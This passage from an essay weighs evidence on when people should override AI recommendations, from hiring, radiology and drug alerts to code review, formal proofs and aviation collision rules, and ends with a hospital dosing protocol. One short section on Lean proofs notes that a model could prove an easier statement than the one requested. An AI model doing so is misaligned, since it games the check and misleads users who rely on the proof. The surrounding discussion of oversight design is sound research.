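Employers face a similar problem, because they never see how the applicants they reject would have done. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who more often went against the test ended up with worse hires. If they had done so because they had useful information the test missed, their hires should have been at least as good as other managers'.

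The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Testing vs. Discretion*, applicants with the top test rating stayed 11 per cent longer than those with a middling one. Length of stay is easy to measure and matters to a firm that has to train each new worker, but a manager who chose a fast worker who left after a year over a slow one who stayed for two would appear to have chosen badly. The finding is good evidence that managers were worse at predicting who would stay, but weaker evidence that they hired worse workers.

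In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave professional radiologists chest X-rays with or without AI predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The radiologists' answers were measured against the assessments of a panel of experienced radiologists, so the right answer was itself partly a matter of judgement. The clinical history, which the AI had not seen, made the radiologists more accurate. The AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

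The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent, although both were based on the same image. These mistakes do not cancel out, because the first makes a radiologist override too often when she disagrees with the AI, and the second makes her too confident when they agree. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could learn to avoid these mistakes, it would usually be better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI help.

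Sometimes giving a human the final say makes people more likely to follow advice without making the advice worse. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a large European savings bank gave some customers investment advice from an AI and others advice from an AI and a human banker, who could change it. The bankers' changes did not lower the quality of the advice, and customers were more likely to follow advice that had come through a banker, especially on riskier investments. Comparing only the quality of the advice would have missed this benefit. A patient might likewise be more willing to finish a course of antibiotics that a doctor had approved, although the doctor could approve it without changing anything.

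### Overriding too much

People are more likely to reject a system's good advice after seeing it make a mistake, a tendency that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called algorithm aversion in a 2015 paper of that name. In several of their experiments, participants used business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some participants first saw a statistical model's predictions and how far off each one was. Everyone then chose whether to bet on the model or on a human forecaster, often themselves. Those who had seen the model make errors were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform them.

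A clinician who reads 20 recommendations a day from a system that is wrong 5 per cent of the time will see about one error a day. If each error she notices makes her trust the system less in general, the 3,500 mg dose could do far more harm than it would have done on its own, because after rightly rejecting it she might also reject sound advice about other patients.

The same researchers found a partial remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Only about a third of participants chose to use a model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but about three-quarters chose it when they could adjust each forecast a little. In a further experiment, limiting adjustments to two points rather than ten made little difference, so people seem to care more about having some control than about how much they have.

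Pride can also lead people to override AI. In an online experiment reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants answered questions about images and could then switch to the answer of an AI that they knew was right 85 per cent of the time. Making them care how they would look to others reduced the share who accepted the AI's advice by 4.5 percentage points. The answers they kept were right about 25 per cent of the time. A senior doctor whose students are watching has at least as much reason to want to look independent.

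For decades, hospitals have used simpler software that warns doctors when a prescription may be dangerous but lets them override the warning. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of these warnings. Most of the software follows crude rules and often flags prescriptions that are fine, so even a high override rate may be appropriate.

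In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Karen Nanji and colleagues studied about 157,000 medication warnings and found that doctors overrode 53 per cent of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged 53 per cent of that sample appropriate. If the sample was typical, doctors rightly dismissed about 28 per cent of all warnings and wrongly dismissed about 25 per cent.

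Doctors' overrides were much worse for some kinds of warning than the average suggests. Doctors overrode nearly four-fifths of the warnings in each of two categories, allergies and kidney function. The reviewers thought that 92 per cent of the allergy overrides were appropriate, but only 12 per cent of the kidney ones. So doctors treated the two kinds alike when they should nearly always have dismissed the allergy warnings and heeded the kidney ones. The bedridden patient's doctor might have ignored a correct warning about his kidneys if she had just clicked through a dozen useless ones about allergies.

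"Appropriate" here means that reviewers approved of the override after reading the chart, and they may have shared the doctors' blind spots. But a later study in intensive care, by Adrian Wong and colleagues (2018), found that actual or potential harm from the drug was about six times as common after overrides that reviewers had judged inappropriate as after those judged appropriate. That is a good sign that the reviewers' judgements reflect real differences in risk to patients.

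### Code that fewer people review

Programming offers evidence about what happens when people check AI's work less thoroughly. At most software companies, a colleague reviews each code change before it is accepted, so a reviewer who rejects a change written by AI is overriding the AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told staff to use AI to double their output. Changes per developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, by which time AI had written about 90 per cent of them.

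Human reviewers could not keep up. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human commented fell from 39 to 21 per cent. By the end, automated reviewers covered 84 per cent of changes. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, though one might have expected it to rise if human review had been stopping many bad changes.

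This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but a reversal happens only when somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. Programmers often write a new fix instead. Undiscovered security holes don't lead to reversals, and neither does code that works now but will be hard to change in two years. The number of bug fixes per developer also grew faster than the number of changes overall, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes were for old errors or for new ones that AI had introduced.

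The study also cannot show that the lost human reviews were worthless. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or developers may have checked the AI's work before submitting it. To find out, the company would have to randomly assign similar changes to human review or automated review alone, then look for defects for much longer than a few weeks.

### What this means for override policies

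Unlimited override, where people act on every disagreement with the system, works badly wherever the system is clearly better than they are. The strongest evidence for it comes from cases where people are better than the system or have important facts that it lacks, though most of the judges had such facts and still did worse than the system.

A graded policy lets people override when some further sign suggests that they are right. The CORA data allow a rough test of one such policy, under which doctors would have kept their own answer only when they disagreed with CORA and found that none of its citations supported its answer. In those disagreements, the doctor was right and CORA wrong in 25 cases, while CORA was right and the doctor wrong in 50.

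| Rule | Right answers out of 736 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the doctor's first answer | 521 | 70.8% |
| What the doctors actually did | 608 | 82.6% |
| Override only if no citation supports CORA | 619 | 84.1% |
| Always accept CORA's answer | 644 | 87.5% |

The graded rule beats what the doctors did, but it is still worse than never overriding. A missing citation doubled the chance that the doctor, rather than the AI, was right, from about one in six to one in three, but that was still too low to justify overriding. Overriding would be justified if following a wrong answer did more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one. A missing citation would also be a good reason to look the question up. The numbers are small and the doctors were not following any such rule, so the exact figures could easily differ in another study.

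In the bail study, a tenth of the judges deserved more freedom to override than the rest, but a court could not have identified them by their experience or by how often they overrode. It could not easily have used their results either, because each judge had about 600 cases and perhaps 110 overrides, and Angelova and colleagues found that this was generally too few to say reliably how good any one judge was. A hospital would have the same trouble grading individual clinicians. It could learn much faster by pooling all clinicians' overrides and sorting them by kind, since a difference as large as the one between allergy and kidney warnings would show up in a few dozen charts.

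None of these studies measures a narrow policy of overriding only clear mistakes. The results count against overriding recommendations because of ordinary disagreement, which is part of the case for the narrow policy, but they do not show that people would apply that policy well. Evidence from ordinary practice would accumulate slowly. If a system is wrong 1 per cent of the time and a fifth of its errors are absurd, a hospital would have to review about 50,000 recommendations to find 100 absurd ones.

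## Designing override around errors that can be seen cheaply

Whether a mistake is clear depends partly on what else the reader can see, so a hospital can design its systems to make some mistakes easier to notice. Bookkeepers used to check sums like Raz's column of thirty numbers by casting out nines. They replaced each number with its remainder after division by nine, which they could find quickly by adding up its digits, and then added the remainders. If the true total is 48,210 and somebody writes 41,210, the remainders disagree (6 from the column, 8 from the written total), so a great mistake becomes a clear one. But the check misses errors that are multiples of nine, including the swapped digits in 42,810. Most safeguards for AI recommendations similarly expose some errors with much less work than redoing the case, but miss others.

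### Dose limits and hard stops

Smart infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a programmed rate, store a library of dose limits. If a nurse enters a dose beyond a soft limit, the pump warns her but lets her continue. If the dose is beyond a hard limit, the pump will not run until she changes it or exits the safety software. A hospital could set soft and hard limits on AI recommendations too. With a hard limit of 10 mg of gentamicin per kilogram, the software would block the 3,500 mg dose before a clinician could approve it.

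*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* covers three years of pump records. Staff tried to exceed a hard maximum 160 times, sometimes by entering doses many times too high. The researchers examined 20 of these attempts and judged 15 to be real discrepancies. The other five may have been nurses running fluid quickly through the tubing before use. Soft maximums produced 10,168 warnings, and staff overrode 79 per cent of them. Some of those overrides were surely right. The remaining warnings led staff to cancel or reprogram 2,093 infusions.

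Limits that are too tight fail because they cause false alarms, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that false alarms can make overriding a habit. A hard limit avoids this only if people can't get around it, and *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* notes that clinicians can do so by switching off the safety software. Patients occasionally need unusual doses, so a hard stop needs a legitimate way through. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes stops that staff can pass only after a significant step, such as consulting a pharmacist.

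*Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes a children's prescribing system that requires a doctor who enters an extreme dose to type exactly the same number again. The designers preferred this to asking for a reason, because a doctor with a good reason to exceed the limit can still mistype the dose. Retyping would work less well if an AI system had supplied the number, since the doctor would be copying the system's mistake, though she would at least have to read it.

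A dose limit would not stop the bedridden patient's 350 mg, because that is an ordinary dose, but the hospital could add a rule that checks the evidence behind the dose. The usual blood test for kidney function measures creatinine, which comes from muscle. If a patient has been in bed for more than two weeks, the software could also request a test for cystatin C, a protein that depends much less on muscle. If the two tests imply very different doses, anyone who compares them will see that something is wrong. This requires only one more blood test, but the hospital can write the rule only if someone already knows that muscle loss affects the creatinine test.

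### Cases the system should not answer

Software can easily check a patient's age, weight and pregnancy status against the group on which the hospital tested its system, but an unusual combination of ordinary values is harder to recognise. Statistical detectors look for such cases by measuring how much a new case differs from the training data, but they can be badly wrong. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on photographs of things like dogs, trucks and horses. The models then rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than photographs like those they were trained on. A detector would probably also pass the bedridden patient, because his chart looks normal.

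A system can also decline to answer when it is unsure. The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when it should, in work on machines that read printed characters (1957 and 1970). Let a wrong answer cost 1 and let passing the case to a person cost *r*. If the system's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering costs 1 − *p* on average, so the system should answer only when

*p > 1 − r*.

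If passing a case on is a twentieth as bad as an error (*r* = 0.05), the system should answer only when it is more than 95 per cent sure. But *r* has to include the clinician's own mistakes. If she gets 10 per cent of such cases wrong, *r* is at least 0.1, and the system should answer whenever it is more than 90 per cent sure.

The clinician's error rate also varies between cases. In learned deferral, developers use records of past human decisions to train a system to hand over the cases that people handle better. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) tested such a method on past British breast-screening data. Compared with the usual reading by two people, it would have produced 25 per cent fewer false alarms without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' work by 66 per cent. However, the test used recorded decisions, and radiologists might read cases differently if they knew they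 were getting only those the system had handed over.

Chow's rule also requires the system's probabilities to be accurate. Adam Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests of language models reward guessing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". Their proposed marking scheme applies Chow's rule by giving one point for a right answer and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong one, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above *t*. With *t* at 75 per cent, a wrong answer loses three points.

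When the system declines, a clinician can take over a prescription, but a machine already infusing a drug needs a safe default. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* suggests that a self-adjusting pump could fall back to a fixed rate within set limits and sound an alarm.

### Second systems and written critiques

If two AI systems recommend different doses, the clinician learns that at least one is wrong without having to work out the dose. This check is less useful the more often the systems make the same mistake. Suppose each is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in two or three cases, and their disagreements will expose about 47 of the first system's errors. But if the second system fails in half the cases where the first fails, and gives the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those 25 cases, the clinician will get no warning of 15 errors.

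Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two large collections of test results. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time in one collection and 60 per cent in the other, at least about double the baseline rate. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so the problem may grow as models improve. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 questions about the world's writing systems and all gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them.

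Buying the second system from another company may not help much. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share confident errors on hard science questions, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may pick up the same misconceptions. For the hospital, a simple dosing formula that uses cystatin C could be a better check than another large model reading the same chart, even if the formula is less accurate.

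A second model can also critique the first one's work. Finding a flaw may take an hour, but checking a specific criticism is often quick. If the criticism is that the dose assumes normal muscle and the patient has been in bed for four months, the clinician can confirm both from the chart. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that critiques helped people catch errors in code. The critic models also invented problems, but people working with a critic reported fewer invented problems than the critic did alone.

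Newer models can flag such errors quite reliably. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible security flaws in 281 open-source projects. Outside firms reviewed 1,900 and confirmed 91 per cent of them. That is much better than most drug alerts, assuming the reviewed reports were typical. But nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119. Even quick checks take a lot of time when there are thousands of them, and people may be wrongly reassured when a model misses a flaw and reports nothing.

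### Making reviewers look

A hospital can also try to make reviewers check more carefully, for example by asking for their own answer before showing them the system's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that this and similar measures reduced over-reliance on AI, though participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded their own answers first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Asking for the clinician's answer first therefore seems to produce more mistaken objections as well as more correct ones, so less reliance on the AI is not always better. It also loses most of the time the system was supposed to save, since the clinician has to work through every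 case. A hospital could instead ask for her answer first on a random 5% of cases, which would keep her in practice and show how her accuracy compares with the system's.

People tend to miss rare errors, and planting errors can help them catch more. Airport security software inserts false images of weapons into X-rays of luggage and tells screeners afterwards whether they caught them. In laboratory searches of simulated baggage, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare ones later. Planting errors also lets a hospital measure how often its staff catch absurd errors much faster than it could in ordinary practice. It might need 50,000 recommendations to encounter 100 such errors, but it can plant 100 at any time. If staff catch 80 of them, the true catch rate is probably between 72 and 88 per cent.

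A wrong dose planted to test clinicians must never reach a patient, so the pharmacy software has to block it even if the clinician signs. These tests cover only the errors that somebody thought of planting. If the tests make staff jumpy, staff may reject sound recommendations more often, so the hospital has to count those rejections too.

Random audits find errors that nobody suspected and that override records therefore miss. But the audits need large samples. If an auditor checks 300 recommendations and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.

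A hospital can also ask clinicians to record a reason for each override. This makes overrides easier to sort, and having to give a reason may change what people do. In a trial by Daniella Meeker and colleagues (2016), doctors who had to write a justification for a questionable antibiotic prescription, visible in the patient's record, cut such prescribing by 7 percentage points more than a control group did. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges*, a trial protocol, describes similar prompts for risky opioid prescriptions. But requiring explanations only for overrides gives clinicians a reason to follow the system that has nothing to do with the patient. Letting them choose from a short list of reasons would reduce this pressure, and so would occasionally asking why they accepted a recommendation.

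### Proofs that a machine can check

A designer can make errors in a mathematical proof easy to catch by having the model write it in a formal language such as Lean or Rocq. Once the model has produced a proof, a small program called a kernel tests whether each step follows by fixed rules. The person relying on the proof doesn't have to read it through or understand its ideas. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that hallucination then does no harm, because the kernel will reject any invalid proof and make the model try again.

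The override rule is simply to reject any proof that fails the check. A failed check shows that the proof is bad, though the theorem may still be true.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) shows how much work this can save. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Reading them at 50 lines a minute would take a person more than two years of full-time work. Humans wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, which a mathematician can read in seconds.

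Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applies the same method to 123 open-source software libraries. Programmers already test these libraries by feeding in huge numbers of inputs and watching for crashes. Anthropic and the company Theorem turned these tests into statements about every input up to a set size. Claude wrote the proofs, sometimes after patching bugs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

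The proofs cover only that property. They apply to 239 entry points in a model of a single-threaded program running on one type of chip. An image library could satisfy the property and still return the wrong picture every time. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about errors of this kind, in which software breaks the unstated rules for how it should work. These errors rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect, so a proof that a program never crashes may leave them all in place.

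In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an AI agent ran 105 million tests on a file-compression program with a verified core. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found a crash in the part that reads archives, which nobody had verified, and a memory error in the Lean runtime, which the proofs had assumed was correct. For such reasons, Alperen Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the properties they have proved (*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, 2026). He adds that they still have to trust the definitions, the model of the machine and the prover.

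The reviewer's main job is therefore to read the statement and the assumptions. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) warns newcomers not to trust an AI-written Lean proof just because it compiles. It recommends keeping the theorem statements in separate files and checking each proof against them, because a model could otherwise prove something easier than what the user asked for.

Nobody can prove that 350 mg is right for the bedridden patient, because no formal statement captures the state of his kidneys. But the hospital could prove that its software never recommends a dose above the hard limit, or never calculates one when the weight is missing. Even valid proofs of this kind wouldn't prevent a wrong dose if somebody typed the newborn's weight into the wrong field.

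### When pilots must obey the machine

Aviation has gone further than medicine by telling pilots to obey a machine with almost no exceptions. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each will be at its closest. At high altitude, it gives a traffic alert 48 seconds before that moment. The pilots should then look for the other aircraft and prepare, but not yet manoeuvre. At 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an order to climb or descend, and the pilots should respond within five seconds.

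Under the legal rule in UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, pilots must follow the advisory immediately, even if air traffic control has told them to do something else, unless following it would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft. According to ICAO (2002), the United Nations aviation agency, once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the earlier instructions.

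The safety exception is narrow. ICAO says that warnings of a stall, sudden wind changes or nearby ground take precedence over the advisory. These warnings let the crew see that the manoeuvre is dangerous without reconsidering where the other aircraft is. Seeing the other aircraft is not enough to justify an override, because the crew may be looking at the wrong one, particularly at night. Conflicting information from the controller is not enough either, because the controller's radar updates more slowly than the cockpit system, as FlightGlobal explains. The rule therefore excludes the evidence most likely to mislead a pilot into thinking the advisory is a clear mistake.

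On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes what happened. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert. It had also disabled his main telephone line, so a German controller who saw the danger could not reach him.

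At 21:34:49 the Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the cargo plane to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the advisory to climb, and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who didn't know about the advisories, repeated his instruction and then reported traffic on the Tupolev's right, when the cargo plane was on its left. Both aircraft descended and collided at 21:35:32, killing all 71 people on both planes.

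Neither crew was reckless. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the most important protection against collision, while the cargo crew had learned to put TCAS first. Since 1997, ICAO's training objectives had called for pilots to follow the TCAS advisory when it conflicted with a controller's instruction, but other documents were ambiguous or contradicted them. A year and a half before Überlingen, two Japanese airliners nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's order against its TCAS advisory. ICAO strengthened its procedures in 2003.

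The case for obedience is stronger here than in the hospital because each advisory depends on the other. TCAS could have told the Tupolev to descend and the cargo plane to climb, and that might have worked as well. But once it had told the cargo plane to descend, descending became dangerous for the Tupolev. If each crew independently did the opposite of its advisory in 5 per cent of encounters, the two aircraft would both climb or both descend in 9.5 per cent. Better judgement about the airspace would not solve this unless each crew also knew what the other would do.

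In Rosen's terms, the advisory has both kinds of authority. It is expert evidence about where the other aircraft is, and it coordinates two crews who have no time to talk. Most drug recommendations provide only expert evidence. A clinician who changes one patient's antibiotic doesn't make another patient's dose dangerous, and she usually has more than 35 seconds to decide. So the collision rule gives hospitals little reason to forbid overrides in general. But they can learn from it to decide before a conflict which instruction takes priority, and to teach everyone the same answer.

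### A protocol for a dosing system

A hospital could combine these measures in a protocol for gentamicin:

| Response | When it applies | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Override | The dose exceeds the hard limit, the patient has a recorded allergy to the drug, the recommendation names another patient, or the patient is a child and the hospital has tested the system only on adults | Don't give the recommended dose. A pharmacist corrects an obvious slip, or prescribes from the hospital's guide if the whole recommendation is in doubt. |
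| Second look | The dose exceeds a soft limit, the two kidney tests disagree, the system is unsure, the recommendation has changed without new data, or the clinician knows something important that isn't in the chart | A pharmacist checks that one point. If it has an innocent explanation, staff follow the recommendation. |
| Follow without review | None of the above, even if the clinician would have chosen another dose | Give the dose. She can record her disagreement for later study. |
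| Sample afterwards | Fifty randomly chosen recommendations a month that staff followed without review, and every override | An auditor works out each dose independently and compares it with later blood tests. |

Clinicians would keep the power to override at any time, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, but the protocol tells them when to use it. The 3,500 mg dose triggers the hard limit. The pharmacist rechecks the 600 mg dose and stops once she sees that the patient weighs 120 kg. She also rechecks the bedridden patient's dose, because his kidney tests give conflicting results. If she can't settle the matter quickly, the patient could have one dose, since his infection is serious, and the laboratory could measure the drug in his blood before the next.

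Suppose the system makes 10,000 recommendations a year and 100 are wrong. The override triggers stop 24, and 18 of these are wrong, the same proportion as in the neonatal study. The pharmacist corrects all 18 and wrongly changes one of the six correct ones. Another 300 recommendations get a second look, and 50 of these are wrong. The pharmacist fixes 30 and wrongly changes 5 correct ones. The hospital ends the year with 58 errors, compared with the 1,030 it would have had with the broad reviewer, who overrides at every disagreement.

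These figures are invented, but they show why the second look should be narrow. If the pharmacist reopened the whole case and spoiled 10 per cent of correct doses, as the broad reviewer does, she would spoil 25 and the net gain would fall from 25 to 5. The 324 checks would take about 27 hours at five minutes each, while reviewing every case at ten minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours.

Among the 9,676 recommendations that staff follow without review, 32 are wrong. A monthly audit of 50 would usually find none of them, but it could reveal a sudden change. If the hospital suspended the system whenever an audit found two or more errors, the normal error rate would trigger a suspension by chance about once in seven years. If a bad update made 5 per cent of these recommendations wrong, the next audit would have about a 72 per cent chance of triggering a suspension.

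The audit can also find kinds of error that nobody has written a rule for. If the hospital had not known about muscle loss, the bedridden patient would have received 350 mg without further review. An auditor who saw from his blood tests that the drug was building up could trace the cause, and the hospital could then order the second kidney test for every patient like him.
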